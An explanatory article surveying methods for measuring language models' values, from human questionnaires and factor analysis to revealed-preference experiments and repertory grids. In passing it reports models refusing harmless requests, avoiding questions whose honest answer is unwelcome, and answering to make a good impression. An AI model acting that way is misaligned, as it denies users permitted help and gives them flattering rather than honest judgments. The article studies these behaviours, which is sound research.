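# Eliciting a Language Model's Own Evaluative Dimensions

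## What it means for an evaluative dimension to be the model's own

People now ask language models for advice and judgment as well as facts. Only some of the differences between possible answers affect which one a model gives. An *evaluative dimension* is a difference, such as cautious versus accommodating, by which someone can judge options or answers better or worse. Researchers studying language models' values have mostly taken these dimensions from theories about people. Newer work tries to recover dimensions from the model itself, using its words, its choices or the activity inside its network.

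Suppose a user asks a model for feedback on a weak business plan for a café. The revenue forecast assumes full tables from the first week. The model praises the concept, points out that nothing supports the forecast, and suggests running a market stall for three months before signing a lease.

A researcher could describe this answer using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) summarises these as a circle, with compatible motives side by side and competing ones opposite. Concern for the owner would count as benevolence, the wish to see the café succeed as achievement, and the market stall as security. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a July 2026 study of its Claude models, uses other terms, including an axis from warmth to rigor. It gives the example of two people who submit the same business plan, one in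 Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of its quality. On the warmth-to-rigor axis, the café answer starts warm and becomes rigorous.

Both descriptions fit the answer, but they differ on which changes to it would matter. Removing only the praise changes little under Schwartz's headings, but moves the answer a long way towards rigor on the other axis. An evaluative dimension is one *the model uses* if changing the options along it changes the model's choice, other things equal. Fitting an answer after the fact is a much weaker property, which almost any sensible vocabulary has.

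*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) gives a working definition of a *value* as a normative consideration that seems to influence a model's response to a subjective question. A *value-laden choice* is one that the facts alone do not settle. The paper's example is career advice, where an answer has to weigh financial security against fulfilment and family expectations. A *taxonomy* is an ordered set of categories, usually broad ones split into narrower ones.

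In a *top-down* method, researchers fix the dimensions before they see any data from the model. *ABench* (2026) draws 16 values, such as justice, peace and dedication, from official frameworks and sociological literature and divides them into 158 narrower ones. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) puts survey questions to 106 models, in about 31.8 million queries, and converts the answers into positions on Schwartz's ten dimensions, so it could not have found a dimension outside those ten. A *bottom-up* method derives its dimensions from the model's words, choices or activations. Huang and colleagues had a model name the values it found in Claude's side of real conversations, which produced a list of 3,307 values.

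### Three meanings of "the model's values"

People call an evaluative dimension the model's own when the model states it, when the model's text expresses it, or when it changes the model's choices. In the café plan example, a researcher could ask the model whether it puts honesty above encouragement and record its answer, which is a *self-report*. The researcher could also have a *labeller model*, a language model that names or scores the values in another model's text, mark "encouragement" and "accuracy" as present in the feedback. Or the researcher could offer the model pairs of draft replies that differ only in bluntness and count how often it picks the blunter one.

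A model's stated values are a poor guide to its behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, and had 151 people rate samples of the same models' open-ended answers. Across five traits, the correlation between self-report and human rating averaged 0.09. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares questionnaire answers with decisions in scenarios and finds a mean correlation of 0.32 for models. The correlation for humans was only 0.41, so the link between stated values and decisions is also loose in people.

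The measured gap between stated and revealed values also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on abstract comparisons between values and on concrete dilemmas. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the rank correlation between the two rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. When those answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, correlations for many models fell to around zero or below, because so few decisive choices remained.

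Expressed values are closer to behaviour, since the evidence is the answer itself. But a label shows only that an answer is encouraging, and the model may have been encouraging because the plan was good or because the user asked for encouragement. Anthropic tries to remove such influences statistically by controlling for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Even so, the company describes its results as normative patterns in responses and does not attribute values to Claude as an agent, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

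*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent example of the choice-changing sense. In its experiment, 20 models each chose between pairs of questions and then answered the one they picked, so the choice had a consequence. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of a question affected the choice when the other features were held constant. Questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome, such as the café owner's request, scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. This means a model would pick such a question about 14% of the time over an otherwise identical one at the reference level. However, the analysis covered only the 15 features the researchers had labelled, so an unlabelled feature that tends to accompany unwelcome truths could account for part of the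 effect.

A dimension can affect a model's choices without the network containing a corresponding concept. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and their physical implementation. A measured aversion to unwelcome truths describes the model's behaviour, and we would need other evidence to tell whether the model represents the concept "unwelcome".

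### Where the researcher's categories get in

Every method in this field follows roughly the same steps. Researchers choose stimuli, collect responses, describe them in some vocabulary, reduce the descriptions to a few dimensions, and name those dimensions. The researchers' own categories can enter at any step, including in work they describe as bottom-up.

The choice of stimuli limits what researchers can find. Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations and used a language model to keep only the 308,210 subjective ones, so values that show mainly in factual answers, such as patience in explaining a tax rule, had little chance of appearing. In Contreras's questionnaire, a habit that no item mentions cannot form a factor. Contreras wrote the items around 12 candidate dimensions from the literature on AI safety and evaluation, using them to guide item writing and not as a hypothesis.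 The factors that emerged do cut across these dimensions, and the broadest draws on 11 of the 12.

Results also depend on the response format. Contreras asked models about the same candidate dimensions using both direct statements and short scenarios, and the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (mean correlation −.067).

The vocabulary also matters, and so does the labeller that supplies it. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models score the same texts on a range of constructs, and a single common component accounts for an average of 60% of the variation in their scores. The figure is 85% for sentiment, so scores on the other constructs depend a good deal on which model does the scoring. Anthropic's labeller, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was one of the three models under study.

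A vocabulary can also omit features that matter to an evaluation. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 chatbot responses rated by people who had first reported how much they cared about seven attributes. Length, formatting and refusal language, none of which were among the seven, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of the seven attributes were. If a model's choices similarly depend on length, a list of value words will miss the effect or record it under another name.

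Reducing the number of values and naming the groups also involve judgment. Anthropic's team merged the 3,307 values into 339 by hand before running any statistics. Huang and colleagues grouped their values with a clustering algorithm and then edited the names of the groups. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) reviews such work and notes that the interpretive labels come after the clustering and that the results need validation and stability checks.

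Researchers can also impose their own dimensions when they study a model's activations. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracts directions in a model's activations that correspond to values, and finds that they form a pattern much like Schwartz's circle. The researchers found this arrangement in the model, but they took the ten values from Schwartz and built one direction for each.

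On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes using pairs of the 3,307 values derived from Claude's conversations to construct dilemmas for twelve models from several companies. The list was bottom-up for Claude but top-down for the other companies' models, for which it was a taxonomy fixed in advance. "Top-down" and "bottom-up" are best read as matters of degree, and the useful question about any study is at which steps the model's behaviour could have overridden the researchers' choices.

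### Differences between models, conversations and options

Dimensions can describe different kinds of variation. Some models are blunter than others, a single model is blunter in some conversations than in others, and one draft reply can be blunter than another when a model is choosing between them. "Blunt versus gentle" might describe all three kinds of variation or only one.

In Anthropic's data, the largest average lean of any model on any axis was 0.24 standard deviations, measured against the spread across all conversations, so knowing which Claude model wrote an answer reveals little about where that answer falls. How much of the variation is specific to a model also depends on the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) estimated that the model-specific share of the reliable variation across test situations ranged from about 4% on a test of capability to about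 97% on tests of whether agents follow policy, with the rest shared by all models.

Psychologists know this problem from studying people. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) gave nine cognitive tasks to 101 adults on about 100 days each. The general factor of intelligence, which is prominent in comparisons between people, was much weaker in each person's day-to-day variation, and the structure of that variation also differed from person to person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes a case in which people who felt more fear also avoided more, but in a few individuals avoidance fell as fear rose.

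Studies that compare language models by their averages risk missing a model's own dimensions. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) takes each model's mean on each behavioural feature and then runs a factor analysis across models, which discards the differences between one model's own runs. The method can also miss what all models have in common. All 20 models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues avoided questions with unwelcome answers. If they had avoided them equally, a factor analysis across models could not have found this dimension, even though it would have shaped every model's choices.

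*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) separates two questions about self-reports: whether they identify the most empathetic of several models, and whether a single model acts more in line with the statements it endorses more strongly. The relation between self-reports and behavior was weak across models. Within a single model it was inconsistent, and for some traits it was reversed.

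### Factor analysis on four values

Most bottom-up studies reduce their data with factor analysis or a similar method, principal component analysis. Suppose a labeller model has scored several thousand answers for four values. The table gives invented *correlations* between the scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together in an exact linear relation, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls in an exact linear relation as the other rises.

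| | Warmth | Encouragement | Rigor | Accuracy | Loading on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| Encouragement | 0.6 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.74 |
| Rigor | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.74 |
| Accuracy | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.74 |

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from answer to answer. Here it adds warmth and encouragement and subtracts rigor and accuracy. A value's *loading* is how strongly it belongs to the component, measured here by its correlation with the weighted sum. The squares of the four loadings add up to 2.2, the component's eigenvalue. Each standardised value has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4 and the *share of variance explained* is 2.2/4, or 55%. The next component explains 25%, and all four values have a loading of 0.5 on it. It separates answers that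 the labeller scored high on all four values from answers it scored low on all four, and may reflect only the length of the answers.

Factor analysis instead assumes that unseen *factors* produce the correlations and that each measurement also has variance it shares with no other. In matrix form, R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where R holds the correlations, Λ the loadings and Ψ the unshared variances. If the analyst lets the factors correlate, two factors fit the table exactly, one for warmth and encouragement and one for rigor and accuracy. Each value loads about 0.77 on its own factor, and the factors correlate at −0.5. The same correlations can therefore be described as either a single axis from warmth to rigor or two distinct dimensions that tend to oppose each other. This matters for real results such as those of Anthropic's study, in which, The Decoder reports, more warmth did tend to come with less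 rigor, but depth and brevity, the poles of another axis, could appear in the same conversation.

The analyst also decides how many dimensions to keep. Principal component analysis extracts components even from noise, so *Beyond Unidimensionality* (2026) uses parallel analysis, which generates 500 random datasets of the same size and keeps only components whose eigenvalues exceed the 95th percentile of those from the random data. In Contreras's data, parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, many of them apparently small artefacts of method. Contreras kept five, based on fit, replication and ease of interpretation.

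Shares of variance are hard to compare across studies because they can describe variation in different things. Anthropic's four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after its controls. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found one component that explains 47.1% of the variation between 50 models in their summary scores on 45 human questionnaires. They named it the "Pinocchio dimension" because it seemed partly to reflect how readily a model claims an inner life. The name fits only part of the component, since people's ratings of the items on six properties, including inner-life content and social desirability, together explained just 22.1% of the variation in how items related to it.

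Two other statistics are common in this literature. *Cronbach's alpha* measures how closely the items of one scale vary together, with a maximum of 1. *Tucker's congruence coefficient* is the cosine of the angle between a factor's loading vectors in two samples. Analysts usually consider the factor the same in both samples if the coefficient is .95 or higher.

Contreras's five factors pass both tests easily, with alphas of at least .930 and congruence of at least .957, but their self-report scores correlated at .09 with human ratings of behaviour. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological traits. According to Lin, they can arise when training that rewards agreeable answers pushes a model's endorsement of many desirable statements up together, which raises alpha even if the statements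 have nothing else in common.

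## Human value questionnaires and benchmarks applied to models

Psychologists have spent decades building questionnaires about what people value. Giving one to a language model is the easiest way to measure its values, because the dimensions, questions and scoring rules already exist, often along with answers from thousands of people. It is also the most top-down method in this field, with many studies taking their categories from Schwartz's theory of basic human values or from Moral Foundations Theory.

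### Schwartz's circle and the moral foundations

Schwartz's theory places nine of the ten values in four groups, which form two opposed pairs.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security (safety and stability), conformity (keeping to social norms), tradition (respect for custom and religion) | Openness to change |
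| Self-enhancement | Achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control) | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. A later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

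The circle predicts that people who rate benevolence highly also tend to rate universalism highly, and achievement and power lower. *Value Portrait* (2025), a benchmark built from real user queries, measures distance on the circle in steps, with benevolence and universalism one step apart and opposite values five steps apart. Researchers usually test the prediction with *multidimensional scaling*, which draws a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. According to *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025), Schwartz's theory and questionnaires developed alongside this technique, whereas personality researchers typically use factor analysis.

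Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, holds that people judge right and wrong by several distinct concerns. Its standard questionnaire covers five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague's fraud, for example, may have to weigh fairness against loyalty. Unlike Schwartz's values, the foundations are not arranged in a circle. Researchers sometimes use the two theories together. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses Schwartz's 19 values to place a statement on the circle and the foundations to describe the kind of moral concern it raises.

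### From an item to a score

An *item* is a single question or statement in a questionnaire. In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, each item describes a person who cares about something, and respondents rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. The current version has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. *AI and My Values* (2026), which gave the questionnaire to people, describes how to score it. The researcher averages the three ratings for a value and subtracts the respondent's average across all 57 items. A model that averages 5.3 on benevolence and 4.7 overall scores +0.6, as does one that averages 4.3 and 3.7. The subtraction removes a general habit of giving high ratings, but it also removes real differences in how much respondents care about everything, so the scores show only their relative priorities.

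Respondents to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how much they agree with moral statements. The score for each of the five foundations is the average of its six items. The scoring doesn't correct for a tendency to give high ratings, which would raise all five scores.

Both instruments ask models to rate themselves, which users rarely ask them to do. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) kept the questionnaires' content but changed the format. The researchers collected 44 inventories covering 453 dimensions and had a language model turn each first-person item into a request for advice. An item such as "I enjoy having a clear structured mode of life" would become a question about whether the user should live that way. The model under test answered freely, and GPT-4 Turbo scored how far the answer leaned towards "yes"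 on a scale from 0 to 10. If an item opposed the value being measured, the researchers subtracted its score from 10. They then averaged the scores for each value. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about the relative scores in 80% of the cases sampled.

All six models, now several generations old, scored high on security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism, and much lower on power. These scores measure what a model recommends to someone else, which may differ from what it would say it values. Ren and colleagues found that asking for advice and asking about the model's own values could produce inconsistent answers. They preferred the advice questions, which they considered closer to actual use.

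### 106 models on ten dimensions

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (September 2026) is the largest recent example. It uses 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and attitudes, and sets each one in 625 backgrounds. The backgrounds combine four aspects of a situation (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy) at five levels each. This comes to about 150,000 queries per model and 16 million for all 106 models, about half of the 31.8 million the paper reports.

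The study turns a model's answers into values with this formula:

v = Σ_q w_q ⊙ Σ_a P(a | q) φ(a)

Here q runs over the 242 questions and a over the possible answers to each. P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and φ(a) converts that answer into a list of ten numbers, one for each Schwartz value. The weight w_q also has one number for each value, which is +1 if the question counts towards that value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it has no bearing on it. ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

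Suppose a question asks whether children should learn obedience, and the researchers have given it +1 for conformity, −1 for self-direction and 0 for the other eight values. One model agrees because its answers generally favour obedience, and another because it tends to go along with whatever a question suggests, but both score higher on conformity and lower on self-direction. A dimension such as cautious versus accommodating has no entry in the score vector v, so its effects are either not recorded or counted toward one of Schwartz's values.

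If each answer has a single numerical score, v consists of ten weighted sums of 242 average answers, so two models' answers could differ in at least 232 independent ways without changing v. Using more models or more queries would make the ten sums more precise but could not increase their number.

Within these limits, the study found that models differ from people. The average distance between people was 0.527 in the study's units, while the 12 closed models it tabulates were on average 0.984 from the human mean. Nine of the 12 were closest to a type of respondent that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of the survey sample. The researchers acknowledge that human scales may miss "non-human values features" and recommend developing methods specific to language models.

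Two studies that use Schwartz's names for values may not measure the same thing. In this study, GPT-3.5 Turbo's dominant values are stimulation, self-direction and hedonism. In ValueBench, it shared the general pattern of high scores on security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism. The studies used different questions, formats and scoring rules, and possibly different versions of the model, so the contrast does not show which profile is right.

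### What fixed categories make possible

The main reason to accept these limits is comparison. If researchers derive separate dimensions for each model, they have no common scale for judging whether one model is more cautious than another. With fixed categories, they can place 106 models and about 95,000 survey respondents on the same ten scales. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) likewise compares models' answers to a questionnaire covering 19 values with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

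In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks researchers to establish *measurement invariance* before comparing a model's scores with people's. Measurement invariance means that a person and a model with the same level of a trait would get the same score. Comparisons between models may need the same check.

The categories also have a known meaning. For example, Schwartz's theory defines achievement and predicts which other values should accompany or conflict with it, so data can contradict the theory. A computed factor such as the "Pinocchio dimension" comes with no such predictions.

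Models are easy to test repeatedly. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options, to place models on two axes from research on the World Values Survey: sacred versus secular, and obedient versus emancipative. They ran each scenario at least 30 times on each of 20 models, and repeated the test in Russian on 11 of them. The models' rankings agreed across topics, roles, languages and sampling temperatures far more than expected by chance, although absolute scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale.

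Stable rankings help people choose between models, but they may reflect something other than values. The option that counted towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios whose direction the researchers could classify automatically, and the order stayed fixed in the main runs. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore keep a high score whatever the scenario was about. A pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but its sample size and effect sizes are missing from the surviving records.

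### Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items

Psychologists' standard way to separate a trait from a habit of agreeing is to include both *forward-keyed* items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and *reverse-keyed* items, where agreement indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. An early study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

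Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much this matters. They gave 56 models 29 instruments covering personality and attitudes to risk, including tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Their analysis assumes that each response has this form:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

The midpoint of the scale is m, the respondent's trait is θ, and k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The *response bias* b is a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of an item's content, and ε is noise. A respondent's average is then θ + b on the forward-keyed items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones.

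On a five-point agreement scale with a midpoint of 3, a model with a trait level of 4 and no bias toward agreeing averages 4 on forward-keyed items and 2 on reverse-keyed items. A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 point toward agreeing averages 4 on both. The two models would get the same score on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items.

Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait than in bias, and a positive one means the reverse. The first two rows of the table cover the Big Five personality traits, for which the human sample had 20,993 people. The last row covers all 29 instruments.

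| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages | −0.69 to −0.82 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Share of variation between respondents due to response bias | 9–16% | 81–90% |
| Correlation between an instrument's share of reverse-keyed items and how closely its items vary together | −0.41 | −0.95 |

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models was 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero. Five models gave the same number to every personality item, but correlations remained positive, at 0.55 to 0.74, when those models were excluded.

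The models' estimated traits lay near the midpoint of the scale, so this result is unlikely to come from every model having the same strong trait, which would leave little variation to measure. A general tendency to agree cannot explain the bias either, because some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones.

The finding is strongest for smaller open models. The 46 open models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, had an average bias of 0.48, compared with 0.23 for the ten proprietary models and 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues consider ten models too few for a separate statistical test.

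They also tested no value questionnaires, and the result applies to some of these more than others. Schwartz's questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items to offset a constant bias, but its standard scoring subtracts a model's overall average from its average on each value. The bias raises both averages by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. Scoring for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no such step, so the bias remains.

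The formula in the 106-model study only partly protects against response bias. If all of a model's answers shift by b, its score on a value shifts by b(p − n), where p and n are the numbers of questions weighted +1 and −1. The bias therefore cancels only when p and n are equal. This could matter for the study's main result, because about 92% of the measured gap between models and national populations came from a shift in average scores, which a response bias would also produce.

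Subtracting an average cannot remove a bias that varies with an item's content, such as a preference for answers that sound good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measures this bias by giving a model the same questionnaire twice, once telling it to answer honestly and once telling it to make a good impression. The difference between the scores indicates the size of the bias.

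### One component across 45 questionnaires

The study by Plisiecki and colleagues that found the Pinocchio dimension suggests that social desirability shapes models' answers. The models answered questionnaires on subjects ranging from personality to values and well-being, one item at a time. The researchers reduced each questionnaire to a single score, based on the main factor in the models' answers, and then looked for shared components. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for only 12.0%.

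To interpret the first component, the researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. If models disagree because some claim experiences more readily than others, they should disagree less when describing someone else's experiences. The researchers built a score from the items on which disagreement fell, and this score correlated with the component at 0.864.

Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis then rated the items. In a joint analysis of 289 items and six rated properties, models that scored high on the component tended to endorse items about inner life (standardised coefficient 0.23) and to reject socially desirable ones (−0.41). The component is named after the first association, although the second is stronger.

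Items about being overwhelmed by emotion and an item about friendship at work correlated positively with the component, while items about impulsivity and loneliness correlated negatively. A habit of giving high answers would not explain this pattern, because it would push most items in the same direction. Company policy on claims of consciousness cannot be the whole explanation either, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 on the component and its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5, in a range from about −10 to 8. The researchers suggest that training after the initial text-prediction stage produces the component, but they did not test this.

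The 47.1% figure also depends on the study's design. The final analysis used only the main factor from each questionnaire, so it left out any further dimensions. These factor scores differ from the trait scores that the questionnaires' own scoring rules would give. Only two models answered every item in one questionnaire about coping with stress.

The separate analyses of each questionnaire kept three factors for Schwartz's survey and two for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. These counts are weak evidence of a failure to reproduce the ten values and five foundations. Points on a circle lie in a plane, so a perfect Schwartz circle would produce two factors for position on the circle, plus a third if respondents differ in how high they rate everything. Psychologists also often combine the moral foundations into two groups, with care and fairness in one and loyalty, authority and sanctity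 in the other. And each analysis used only about 35 models to estimate the relations between 30 or more items.

Even a factor structure that matches the human one needs checking. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that random factor solutions could exceed a congruence of 0.85 on a 17-item, three-factor questionnaire, so some researchers compare a match with results from shuffled data.

### Is the answer format to blame?

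A questionnaire can fail because the respondent lacks the trait or because the questions are a bad way to detect it. Meyer and colleagues leave open which explanation applies. Many of their items presuppose a body or a social life, such as "I like to go to parties", so a model's answer may reveal little about how it behaves. Lin also warns that a model can have a capability and fail to show it in a particular test. For example, a model might consistently put benevolence ahead of achievement when giving advice but have no stable way of expressing this as a number from 1 to 6.

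If so, changing the format should help. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of a questionnaire's items, which no one had yet tested. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* uses a *Q-sort*, in which the respondent sorts statements into a fixed number of places from least to most important and so cannot rate everything highly. Other researchers replace the human questionnaires with ones written for models, or with a five-factor value system built from models' own text.

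Free text provides some of the best evidence for this reply. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) had one language model break a text into short statements that reveal what its writer cares about. A second model, which they trained for the task, judged whether each statement supported or opposed a given value, and the researchers averaged the results for each writer. Multidimensional scaling then partly recovered Schwartz's circle, with related values generally close together and opposed groups further apart, although conservation was out of place.

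Those texts were 791 blogs written by people, so the result shows that the method can find the circle without a rating scale, but not whether the circle exists in models. Part of the pattern may also come from the labeller model. If it tends to credit the same sentence to both benevolence and universalism, the two will correlate whatever the writer values. Ye and colleagues then applied the method to 17 language models and four value theories. They report more valid results than questionnaires gave, but some other value systems, including one based on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, predicted the models' safety scores better than Schwartz's did.

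Tests on models themselves give mixed support for the circle. Didenko and colleagues note that *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* recovered it from questionnaire answers under some prompts. That study gave each model the questionnaire many times, sometimes varying the persona the model had to adopt. Correlations across personas show how a model portrays different people, which is different from what guides its own advice. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* found a circle-like pattern in models' activations, but only in the directions for what unprompted and prompted expressions of a value had in common. Two components captured 72.5% of the variation among these directions. The directions for the differences between the two kinds of expression did not form a circle.

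Didenko and colleagues cite a benchmark called STONIC that compared questionnaire answers with free-text responses from the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.04, almost no agreement. The two formats should at least roughly agree if free text simply gave a clearer reading of the same values. The questionnaire, the free-text method or both may be at fault, or the models may apply different priorities in the two settings.

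Even a clear circle would be weak evidence that a model uses Schwartz's dimensions. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* found those dimensions about as well as human data did, using embeddings of the survey questions (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) without anyone's answers. A model could therefore reproduce the circle from what it has learned about how people write about values, regardless of what affects its choices. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality were related to one another as theory predicts, but none of the tests predicted how the models behaved on related tasks.

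## Repertory grids and similarity judgments

In 1955 the psychologist George Kelly published the *repertory grid*, an interview method that offered an alternative to questionnaires with fixed categories. Respondents supply their own distinctions and then rate things on them, so the interviewer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether benevolence or achievement will matter.

The repertory grid comes from Kelly's personal construct theory, which holds that people interpret and predict events using two-ended distinctions, or *constructs*, such as honest versus evasive. In *A Manual for Repertory Grid Technique*, Fransella, Bell and Bannister (2004) point out that the opposite end often shows what a construct means. Someone who contrasts "honest" with "evasive" means something different by "honest" than someone who contrasts it with "tactful". They also warn that a construct is "a discrimination,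 not a verbal label", so two people can use the same word for different constructs.

Each construct also has a *range of convenience*, the set of things it applies to. Fransella and colleagues describe a man who sorts only women into attractive and unattractive. If the interviewer makes him sort everyone, he may put all the men under "unattractive", and the results will then link constructs that he does not connect.

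The manual uses an imaginary psychologist called Fred to explain why ratings reveal something about the rater. Fred judges 100 people as cold-eyed or warm-eyed and as mean or generous. He calls 28 of the 30 cold-eyed people mean, but only 19 of the 70 warm-eyed ones, a correlation of 0.61. Because Fred made both judgments, the correlation could equally reflect a real link between eyes and generosity or his own association of cold eyes with meanness. Grid analysis treats the ratings as evidence about the rater.

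### The interview step by step

1. The researcher chooses the *elements*, the things to compare, such as people the respondent knows or several answers to one question.
2. The researcher presents three elements, a *triad*, and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third.
3. The respondent names the opposite of that quality, and the researcher records both ends as one construct.
4. The researcher asks why the difference matters, which often produces further constructs. This step is called *laddering*.
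5. The researcher repeats this with new triads until the respondent stops producing new constructs.
6. The respondent rates every element on every construct, often from 1 to 7.
7. The researcher analyses the table of ratings, usually by correlating the constructs and looking for groups or components.

In an example from the George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods*, a woman compares her mother, her father and herself. She says that she and her mother trust people, whereas her father is suspicious of their motives. She then rates her mother 1 and her father 5 on a scale from trusting to suspicious. With 15 such scales (constructs) and 10 people (elements), she would make 150 ratings. The society reports that the amount of new information starts to decrease after about 15 to 20 constructs and a similar number of elements.

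Laddering can go up or down. Suppose a respondent prefers feedback that names the flaw first to feedback that opens with praise. Asking why this matters leads up to a broader construct, perhaps "lets the owner fix the plan" versus "lets the owner find out too late". Asking what makes one piece of feedback seem harsher leads down to a concrete feature, such as whether the criticism comes in the first sentence. Downward laddering is probably more useful with a language model because it ends in features a researcher can vary. Each upward step is another self-report, and a fluent model could get from almost any starting point to "honesty" or "wellbeing" in a few steps.

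Baum (2020), in *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique*, tested the interview on what makes network diagrams easier to read, a question that earlier experiments had partly answered by showing that 13 features affect readability. Three groups of ten students compared randomly generated diagrams, three at a time, and every group named all 13 features. Between them, the groups also named 11 published features for which Baum found no such experimental evidence, and two that were new to the literature.

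So the interview elicited every feature that researchers already knew to matter, although the students did not distinguish those features from the rest in their answers. Baum also had to use some judgment to translate the students' wording into measurable features. Baum skipped the rating step because the aim was to elicit the constructs themselves.

### Adapting the grid to a language model

No published study appears to have run a full repertory grid on a language model's value choices. Pavlović, in *Constructivist psychology principles of human–AI collaboration*, uses Kelly's theory to guide the design of generative AI chatbots that involve the user more actively. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025), in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, used grids, but the respondents were twelve human experts and the subject was military AI.

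Work with people shows that grid elements can be moral situations. Winter (2026), in *Personal Construct Psychology*, describes a pilot study whose elements were situations that could be regarded as genocide. Some participants judged some of these very positively, especially when the group they identified with could be seen as the perpetrator. Researchers have also built grids from existing text, including a book by the serial killer Ian Brady. They could do the same with a model's past conversations, but the constructs would then depend heavily on who coded the text.

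The elements in a model's grid should come from the model's own choices. A researcher could offer the model several responses to each of a few dilemmas, record which it picks, and use both the chosen and the rejected responses as elements. The rejected ones are needed because respondents rarely mention what all the elements have in common. All of Baum's diagrams were black, for instance, so no one could be expected to produce a construct about colour. Similarly, if every element recommends telling the truth, the model may never produce a construct about honesty, however much honesty affects its choices. Baum suggests adding placeholders such as an ideal and a worst example. Answers from other models would also widen the range.

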